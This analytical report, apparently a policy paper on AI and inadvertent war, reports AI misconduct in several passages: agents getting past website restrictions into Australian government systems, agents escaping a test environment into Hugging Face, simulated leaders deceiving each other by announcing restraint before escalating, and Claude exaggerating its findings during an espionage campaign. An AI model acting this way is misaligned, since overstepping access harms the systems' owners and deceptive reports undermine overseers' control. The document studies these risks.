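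### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, affected soldiers well before language models existed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Later reviews criticised the system's reliance on automatic classification and found that training had encouraged crews to trust it.

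Chatbots may encourage the same habit in people who have plenty of time. Defense One (2026) applies research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender" to military analysts. In those experiments, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were correct. In the first experiment, people with access scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the pattern.

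Defense One reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but their increased confidence suggests that many relied on it because they never noticed the error. If so, telling analysts to reject answers they know to be false will not help much, because they first need a way to find out which answers are false.

An analyst's leading question can draw a misleading answer from a chatbot. Defense One also cites a Princeton paper on "sycophantic" chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. The paper reports that a popular chatbot's ordinary responses could make people more confident in an idea they already held without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who suspects smuggling and asks whether a cargo could be meant for a nuclear programme may receive a fluent explanation of why it could. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the facts in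 the answer might be accurate even if its conclusion is wrong.

Experience with AI seems to help people judge when to trust it, although a little experience may be worse than none. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those with some knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

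Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, who had no military training and nothing at stake. Professional analysts should know more about aircraft or shipping, and they have colleagues who can object. But they work to deadlines and may handle far more reports than anyone could check by hand, which is the usual reason for giving analysts a chatbot. Automation bias could therefore be either weaker or stronger in a command centre than in the survey.

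People would still make mistakes without the machine. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. They made the kind of error Jervis describes, seeing an attack because they expected one. Better use of the computer might have prevented it.

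Pressure from superiors can also weaken checks. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Officials complained that AI tools and safety standards varied across the government, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting. Schuler adds that there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output. If superiors measure progress by how widely people use AI, analysts have less reason to point out that a chatbot's answer might be wrong.

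Authoritarian governments already had a version of this problem before AI. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese officials filter intelligence to match what their leaders expect, and compares the result with Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine. It warns that heavy reliance on AI could add to China's false sense of military readiness. Generals who withhold bad news from a dictator also choose the AI system's data and decide which of its findings he sees, so they can block bad news that the system could otherwise give him. A system trained on reports that exaggerate an army's strength will also exaggerate it.

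### The nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983

The best-known cases of false information from a machine reaching a government come from the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president aboard.

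Data from a simulated attack, meant for testing or training, had entered the live warning system. It looked realistic on the screens because it was designed to. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have picked up a real attack, and none had detected any missiles. The alarm ended within minutes. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

Many accounts of the 1979 false alarm say that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a phone call in the middle of the night and was about to wake President Jimmy Carter when he learned that there was no attack. But the 1979 alarm occurred in the morning, Washington time, so the story more likely comes from June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm.

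On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to decide within minutes what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, reasoning that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

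People often credit Petrov with saving the world, though some specialists argue that Soviet commanders would have waited for radar to confirm an attack before launching. Petrov removed a serious risk even if other safeguards remained. Relations with the United States were very poor, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a warning from Petrov, the duty officer, would have reached leaders who already feared a surprise attack.

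In both alarms, officers could compare the warning with a separate set of sensors unaffected by the error. The analyst in 2026 apparently had no such simple test for the contents of a ship. Checking them might require another intercept, an informant in the port or a physical search, which the military was about to attempt. However, a cargo ship takes days to reach its destination, whereas a missile arrives within half an hour. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to reread the report and could have delayed the operation if they were still unsure.

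### Governments that believed a fake

A fabricated threat attributed to a foreign leader can be harder to check than a false missile warning, because leaders do sometimes make threats. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, still responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too".

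Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the threat was entirely fictitious, and the matter went no further. Israel and Pakistan are more than 3,000 kilometres apart and were not in a crisis. No evidence suggests that Asif's message affected Pakistan's nuclear forces. The case shows that a minister in a nuclear-armed government could skip a check that would have taken a minute, but not that his government would have launched an attack without checking.

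In late November 2008, while India was still dealing with a terrorist attack on Mumbai, somebody telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, pretending to be India's foreign minister, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, contacted the real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, who said he had made no such threat. The caller needed only a telephone and a plausible manner, but a hoaxer today could also use AI to clone the current minister's voice from public speeches.

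The hacking of the Qatar News Agency in May 2017 did far more damage than either of these. Soon after midnight on 24 May, intruders posted false remarks by Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, in which he praised Iran and Hamas. Qatar quickly announced that hackers were responsible, but television channels in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the remarks as real. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their borders or airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

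The correction came early but failed because the blockading governments had reasons to ignore it. They had quarrelled with Qatar for years over its support for the Muslim Brotherhood, its links with Iran and its television network Al Jazeera. *The Washington Post* later reported that American intelligence officials believed the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. If the officials were right, at least one of the blockading governments knew that the quotations were false, and the hack would have been a pretext for a deliberate blockade, not the cause of a miscalculation.

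It is also unclear how close the dispute came to war. In September 2017 the emir of Kuwait, who was mediating, said that military action had been prevented. The four blockading states replied that they had never considered military action. The episode is good evidence that fabricated statements can help start a serious crisis, but it does little to show that a government would have behaved differently if it had known the truth.

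Impostors have since used AI to try to deceive politicians directly. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with somebody who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller's questions, such as whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, seemed out of character, so Cardin ended the call and alerted the authorities. In mid-2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. American officials described the attempt as unsuccessful.

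Claims that Pakistani and American leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images need qualifying. After the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistan Air Force the undisputed king of the skies, which the newspaper had not done. Dar seems to have relied on a fake front page, apparently made with AI, that was circulating online. He spoke several days after the ceasefire, and the fake praised his own country, so it gave him no new reason to fight.

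American officials have had to respond to AI images that did not fool them. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and briefly moved share prices. The local fire department and the Pentagon denied the same morning that there had been an explosion. Few false reports are easier for the military to check than one about its own headquarters. An invented massacre in a remote border village would take much longer to check, and a leader might have to answer questions about it before anyone could reach the village.

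### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of what might happen if AI systems made the decisions themselves. Copies of the same language model controlled eight fictional countries. In each of 14 turns, they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion, some with a cyber-attack and some with no hostile event.

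All five models in the study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even in games that began peacefully. They built up their armies in response to each other, much like the spiral Jervis described. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the additional training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." A government would be unlikely to choose a model without this training as an adviser, and all five models are now obsolete.

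These games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but differed on others, and they could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. The discussions they simulated between players also contained little real disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the players' decisions, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to predict how an unusual foreign leader will behave.

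In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which used much more capable models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

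At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, however badly it was losing. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked retaliation more often than compliance. Models also deceived each other by announcing restraint before they escalated.

Time pressure changed the results sharply. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it won three-quarters of its games and was willing to make large nuclear attacks near the deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem safe.

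Payne's simulation also included accidents, which sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the more violent action and did not know it was unintended, so it could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. Two of the all-out nuclear wars resulted from this kind of accidental escalation.

A real AI adviser would not necessarily recommend nuclear war 95 per cent of the time. The models were playing a game with a winner, in scenarios designed to produce a nuclear crisis, and nobody would die if they lost. They may have imitated the fiction and strategic theory in their training data, much of which describes escalation because a crisis without it makes a dull story. Newer models have also replaced all three. The more useful finding is that a small change in the situation, such as adding the kind of deadline common in real crises, can greatly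 change a model's behaviour.

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that no leader would let a chatbot decide whether to go to war. Governments have strong reasons to keep that power. In 2024, China and the United States, the largest AI rivals, publicly affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but neither government has an obvious motive to break it.

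The objection works well against the idea of an AI president but much less well against the danger in the Chinese ship case, where humans controlled every decision. An analyst chose to use the chatbot, officers planned the boarding, and nobody would have boarded the ship without a human order. But these people were acting on a false belief, and human control doesn't correct a false belief unless someone looks at the evidence. The senators made a similar point when they warned that AI errors in intelligence could prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary".

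An AI adviser could also mislead a leader without stating anything false. It might present three military options and one weak diplomatic option, or describe an opponent's ambiguous move as preparation for war. A leader who read only the summary would still make the final choice, but only from the options the AI had listed. None of the simulations above measured this influence, because the models played against each other with no human to overrule them. A better test would give experienced officials an assistant that was sometimes wrong, as Shaw and Nave did with puzzles, and record how often they noticed the error before ordering an attack.

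## What automated cyber operations can do, and how they exceed their orders

By late 2026 AI agents could carry out most of a cyber intrusion by themselves, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. An automated tool can therefore already break into another state's network, which is the first step in the cyber route to war. The danger depends partly on whether the tool does only what its owner wants. Self-copying programs have escaped their makers' control since the 1980s, and in June 2026 OpenAI agents entered Australian government systems that nobody had told them to enter.

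### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow the same general sequence. The intruder chooses a target, studies its computers from outside and finds a way in. The first computer is rarely the one the intruder wants, so the intruder then moves through the network, collecting passwords and learning what each machine does. The intruder copies data or damages something only at the end.

The most detailed public account of AI carrying out cyber operations is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, an American AI company, discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed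 a handful of successful break-ins.

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and set up the campaign |
| Studying them | Mapped several organisations' systems at the same time | Almost nothing |
| Getting in | Found weaknesses and prepared ways to use them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to sensitive systems |
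| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding and using a weakness, and the human operator spent between two and ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At six minutes of review for every two hours of machine work, one person could supervise 20 intrusions at once. That person would formally authorise every break-in but know little about any of them, much like the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship because of a report they had not checked.

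Claude also exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Such mistakes are mostly a nuisance in spying but could be worse in a military network, because an agent that is wrong about what it has found may also be wrong about whose computer it is using.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for not naming the victims or publishing technical traces that other investigators could look for. But the account is mainly about how customers used Anthropic's own product, which the company is well placed to know.

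### How far the method has spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals, activists and several states' intelligence operators had adopted similar methods. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its tools automatically whenever security software recognised them. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, which makes attribution harder.

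People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these cases. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so automation seems to have increased the number of intrusions more than the harm each one did.

Most attackers also use AI for more limited tasks than this. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises an Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts. About 67 per cent used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent used it to help them move through a network they had already entered.

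One case in Anthropic's September report came closer to preparation for war than most of the intrusions did, though it involved no break-in. A user with links to Iran had Claude collect public information about US naval forces in the region and turn it into handbooks with recommendations for targeting them. The material included names of American personnel taken from photograph captions, identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also compiled known weaknesses in satellite terminals and other shipboard equipment. Anthropic banned the account and informed government authorities. Anthropic does not report that Iran used the handbooks in an attack.

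All this information was public, so the US Navy would have had no intruder to detect. A government that watches only its own networks for signs of an attack would miss this kind of preparation, yet it might react strongly to a much less threatening theft of files.

### What tests of cyber ability show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, that length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

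Two models that appeared in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did so much better than the trend predicted that the test could barely measure their ability. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt.

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models must attack in many connected steps. One range imitates a company's network and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. These results probably overstate how well the model would do against a competent military, because the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to the first computer.

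Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed a few months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar figure in October in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter average gap of four months for general ability in early 2026.

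The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that became available to download in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model finished the hardest range.

These models are also cheap to use. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

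No company can watch or ban people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as the Chinese propagandists did, so the public record probably misses many intrusions. As these models improve, governments may know less about AI-run intrusions even while their number rises.

### Spreading beyond the target

An operation can exceed its owner's intentions without any AI. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and its owner may have no way to stop it.

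The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the designers made the worm spread by itself, including on USB drives. It spread beyond Natanz, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. It harmed few computers outside the plant, because it attacked only equipment set up like the plant's. But its spread helped outside researchers find it, which exposed a secret operation against Iran, whose government had not known why its centrifuges were breaking.

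NotPetya had no comparable limit. In June 2017 hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Within hours it had spread from Ukrainian offices to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug manufacturer Merck, and it made data unrecoverable wherever it ran. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

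Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether its officers wanted to hurt foreign companies, misjudged how far the program would spread, or did not care. The Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims, which suggests that at least some of the damage was unintended.

An AI agent could be more discriminating than a worm, because it can read the files on a computer, recognise that it has reached a hospital instead of an army headquarters, and stop. But it can also spread without copying itself, by using one organisation's connections to enter others. In one criminal case that Anthropic describes, hackers broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A state that entered a supplier to reach an enemy's defence ministry could end up in the networks of neutral countries, especially if it had told the agent to collect everything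 it could.

### Continuing after the politics have changed

An operation can suit a government when it begins but become dangerous once that government wants to calm a crisis. This happened with human agents in 1962. The Soviet Union agreed on 28 October to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the American government suspended sabotage operations against the island two days later. According to Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, a sabotage team the United States had already sent still blew up a Cuban industrial facility on 8 November.

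Automated operations can also continue without new orders. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's September account had 13 agents that collected public material, including from US military websites, on a fixed schedule with no person involved. The Russian group's scheduled jobs automatically renewed its stolen access and copied victims' online files. If Russia had agreed to a ceasefire that included an end to hacking, those jobs would have continued until somebody stopped them.

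Software should usually be easier to stop than a sabotage team behind enemy lines, because an agent connected to its owner can receive an order to stop within seconds. But the order will not reach an agent inside a network cut off from the internet, and a leader cannot give it without knowing that the operation exists. An automatic stop date would help in both situations. Stuxnet's designers, for example, programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Such a date works only if the designers guess correctly how long the political situation will last.

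It is reasonable to infer from how the tools work, and from what happened in 1962, that an AI-run operation could continue against its own government's wishes. Anthropic does not describe a case in which this happened.

### The Australian breach

An AI agent can also pursue a permitted goal by forbidden means. In 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model by having it look up answers to questions about Australia, including one about public health spending. The model got around the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and reached private files.

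| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity during a review of its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government by email |
| 23 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, reveals the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 1 October | OpenAI tells officials in New South Wales about another incident |
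| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary hearing |

Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* dates the breach to 18 June, which means the government heard about it 12 weeks later, roughly four weeks after OpenAI found it. The warning went to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

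OpenAI said the model had accessed internal file names and health statistics that did not identify individuals, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese also said that no personal information was exposed. The subtitle of Hall's article refers to "health care records", which makes the breach sound more serious than OpenAI or Albanese described.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the health department in the state of Victoria. OpenAI listed a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but said that the model's activity there "seemed consistent with public access". In the incident OpenAI disclosed in October, a model gathered summary fire statistics that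 the New South Wales parks service did not make public. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that state officials believe this also happened in June.

Albanese called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" and promised legal consequences. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long to inform his government and had done so in the wrong way. OpenAI replied that it had waited to investigate and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Kwon told the hearing that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

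No one at OpenAI appears to have wanted the model to break in. It was trying to answer a question, and the barriers in its way were too weak to stop it. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Smalley and Greig that agents can keep pursuing an objective when the obvious route is blocked, and that developers should not rely on an agent to contain itself. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also said its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the activity in Australia.

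### Similar incidents at AI companies

OpenAI found the Australian breaches because it was already investigating a more serious incident. In July two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site AI developers use to store and share code. ABC News reports that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI publicly confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face revealed the attack. Over the summer OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website. They also copied public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without permission from the people training them.

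Other companies have had the same problem. Anthropic revealed in July that during testing its models had broken into at least three organisations, which it did not name. The Straits Times reports that a consumer version of Google's Gemini entered several systems by guessing login details.

These incidents make it unlikely that one careless company is to blame. They don't show how often agents behave this way, because nobody has published the number of tests in which an agent had the chance to break in and did not.

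An intelligence agency would have a different version of the same problem, since it wants its agent to break in. Suppose it tells the agent to copy documents from a military network and change nothing. If security software blocks the copying, the agent might switch that software off, and the same computers might also handle warnings of an attack. An agent sent only to spy would then have disabled part of the other side's defences. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, people approved the main steps but left Claude to work alone for hours between them, long enough for a mistake like this.

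### A thought experiment: the same breach in a rival's military network

Nothing like the following has happened. Suppose OpenAI's question on 18 June had been about the Chinese navy's fuel consumption instead of Australian health spending. The model finds a logistics website run by the Chinese armed forces, gets around its restrictions in the same way, and copies some totals and a list of file names.

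The information would be more sensitive, even if the amount were the same. Fuel deliveries can reveal which ships are preparing to sail, and file names can reveal what a navy is planning. China would have good reason to treat the intrusion as the work of American intelligence.

The delay in discovering the breach would matter even more. OpenAI did not know about the real breach until mid-August. If Chinese officials had noticed the intruder in early July and complained to Washington, the American government would have sincerely denied responsibility. If asked, OpenAI would have done the same, unaware that its denial was false. When the company found the truth in August, its admission would have sounded like a cover story invented after the first denial failed.

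OpenAI would also have had a harder choice about whom to tell. It could email an Australian agency directly, but an American company that had accidentally collected Chinese naval data would probably go to its own government first. US officials might prefer to say nothing, or might want to see the data. If they looked at it, that would be very close to espionage, even though the company had collected the data by accident.

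Australia had strong reasons to accept an apology that China would not have. It is an American ally and wants AI companies to build data centres there. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias, told Hall that the two sides "should be able to figure it out" because Australia wants OpenAI in the country.

Even so, China would most likely respond with an angry protest. Armed forces generally keep their most important systems off the public internet, so an agent looking for statistics would probably reach only a minor website. China also already expects the United States to spy on it. The breach would be much more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan, when Chinese commanders would already be looking for signs that American forces were about to act.

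## How a cyber intrusion could be mistaken for the start of a war

A defender who finds foreign software in a military network can often work out what it has done. In a crisis, the defender urgently needs to know what the software's owner will do next, but the owner may not have decided. The defender may also blame the wrong country, or find the software in a network that nuclear forces depend on. Automation could leave the defender less time to assess the intrusion.

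### Spying looks like preparing to attack

An army can build and test a missile on its own territory, but a cyber-attack on a particular radar network or power station usually takes months of work inside the target's network, because the attackers have to learn how it runs before they can break it. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), by the cyber security scholar Ben Buchanan, is based on this difference. A state that merely wants the option of attacking in a future war has to break in during peacetime.

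States also break into computer networks to protect themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned which targets they had chosen. But any intruder in an important network is a threat, whatever the motive, because access gained for defense can also be used to attack. The hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco needed no more access than a purely defensive spy would. Two governments that only want to be safe can therefore frighten each other, a problem known as the security dilemma.

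An intruder's purpose can also change. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) cites some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had originally broken in to spy. A Chinese military textbook from 2013 describes switching from surveillance to attack as a matter of pressing a key. Even if Washington truthfully told Beijing that a program in a Chinese command network was only collecting information, Chinese commanders would have little reason to relax, because Washington could later use the same access to attack.

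Spies may also do damage by accident. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, said that a bungled espionage attempt cut Syria off from the internet in 2012, though Buchanan cautions in Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017) that the details are hard to verify.

An intruder's location can suggest whether the aim is spying or sabotage. A power station's control system holds few secrets, so an intruder there is more likely to be planning sabotage than one in a foreign ministry's email. A military command network is useful for both, and misjudging an intruder's purpose there could do the most harm. Defenders also search harder once a crisis begins. They may find a program that has been in the network for years and, without time to establish its age, mistake it for a new intrusion.

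Buchanan and Cunningham describe two ways that discovering an intrusion could lead a leader to use force. The leader may strike out of fear that an attack is coming, or may already want to fight and treat the intrusion as a further reason. But a leader may also hold back, either because cyber-attacks seldom do enough damage to justify a war or because even serious damage would be less harmful than fighting. Leaders are more likely to act out of fear if nobody in the room understands networks, since a minister may mistake what a technician would see as routine spying for the start of an attack.

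Buchanan and Cunningham looked for signs of this danger in American and Chinese documents. American officials were aware of it. In 2012 Barack Obama signed a secret directive, later leaked by Snowden, that required the president's approval for any cyber operation, including espionage, that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences. Chinese military writers recognised that spying and attack use the same methods, but did not discuss how a rival might misread Chinese spying. The 2013 textbook judged that reconnaissance was unlikely to start a war.

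Buchanan and Cunningham suspect that Chinese officers had overlooked the danger, but accept that their evidence could also mean the officers were right to think it small. Their Chinese sources are now old, and China reorganised its cyber forces in 2024.

Governments may have become used to intrusions. For *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), Booth and Reddie ran 394 war games in which 1,090 players could threaten each other before anyone acted. Players who faced a possible cyber operation made threats far less often than those who faced a physical attack, even though threats worked about equally well against both. Booth and Reddie interpret this as resignation. That is reassuring about everyday espionage, but a government resigned to intruders in its personnel files might still panic if it found one in its missile-warning system.

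### Blaming the wrong country

Attribution involves more than tracing a computer. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes whose system carried out an operation from who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, because answering one question does not answer the others. In the Australian breach, for instance, OpenAI deployed the model, but nobody ordered the break-in.

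Investigators usually begin with technical traces, such as the servers an intruder used or code that resembles earlier malware. But intruders can hijack a stranger's server and copy another group's code. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, therefore says that tracing an operation to a government's own computers is usually not enough to prove that the government was responsible.

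The American government blamed the wrong country in February 1998. Iraq had barred UN weapons inspectors from several sites, and the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region. That month, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified American military systems, in a case later called Solar Sunrise. Investigators traced some of the activity to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways to Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

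James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) quotes the White House official Richard Clarke as saying that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible for an intrusion into US military computer systems. The systems handled logistics and administration, and a general on the Joint Staff worried that disabling even some of them could delay a deployment. After three weeks, investigators identified the culprits as two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who had guided them.

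Solar Sunrise is good evidence that a crisis can make an innocent country look guilty, but much weaker evidence that a misread intrusion can cause a war. The United States was already preparing to bomb Iraq for other reasons, and it did not fear losing its forces to an Iraqi first strike. Officials also had some doubt, saying they had no evidence that the intruders meant to disrupt the deployment, as Democracy Now! (1998) reported on 26 February.

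A last-minute agreement with Iraq averted military action that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. But if the crisis had peaked two weeks earlier, American leaders would have had to decide on military action before the investigators had finished.

Unlike the teenagers, who were not trying to frame Iraq, the hackers who disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018 tried to frame Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The part of their malware that wiped files contained a "Rich header" identical to one in Lazarus malware. A Rich header is a hidden record that Microsoft's tools add to a program to list what was used to build it.

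According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, analysts exposed the forgery by noticing that the record described a program built with tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist then. They also found a second version of the program, apparently made in a hurry just after the attack, in which the hackers had forgotten to insert the fake record.

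Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February and distrusted it from the start because it seemed too good to be true. They presented their evidence in early March, in *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). By then, American officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russia was responsible. More than two and a half years after the Games, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, including NotPetya, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

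Experts saw through the forgery within weeks, which is fast for a criminal investigation but could be far too slow for a military crisis. The comparison has limits, because the Olympics did not take place during such a crisis. North Korea had sent athletes, and its relations with the South were improving. A government that already expected a North Korean attack might have accepted the fake clue more readily.

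AI could help both forgers and investigators. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-generated disinformation might hide who carried out an attack. A careful AI agent might not have forgotten the fake record in the second version. But an investigator's agent could compare a suspicious file with thousands of others in minutes.

### Networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

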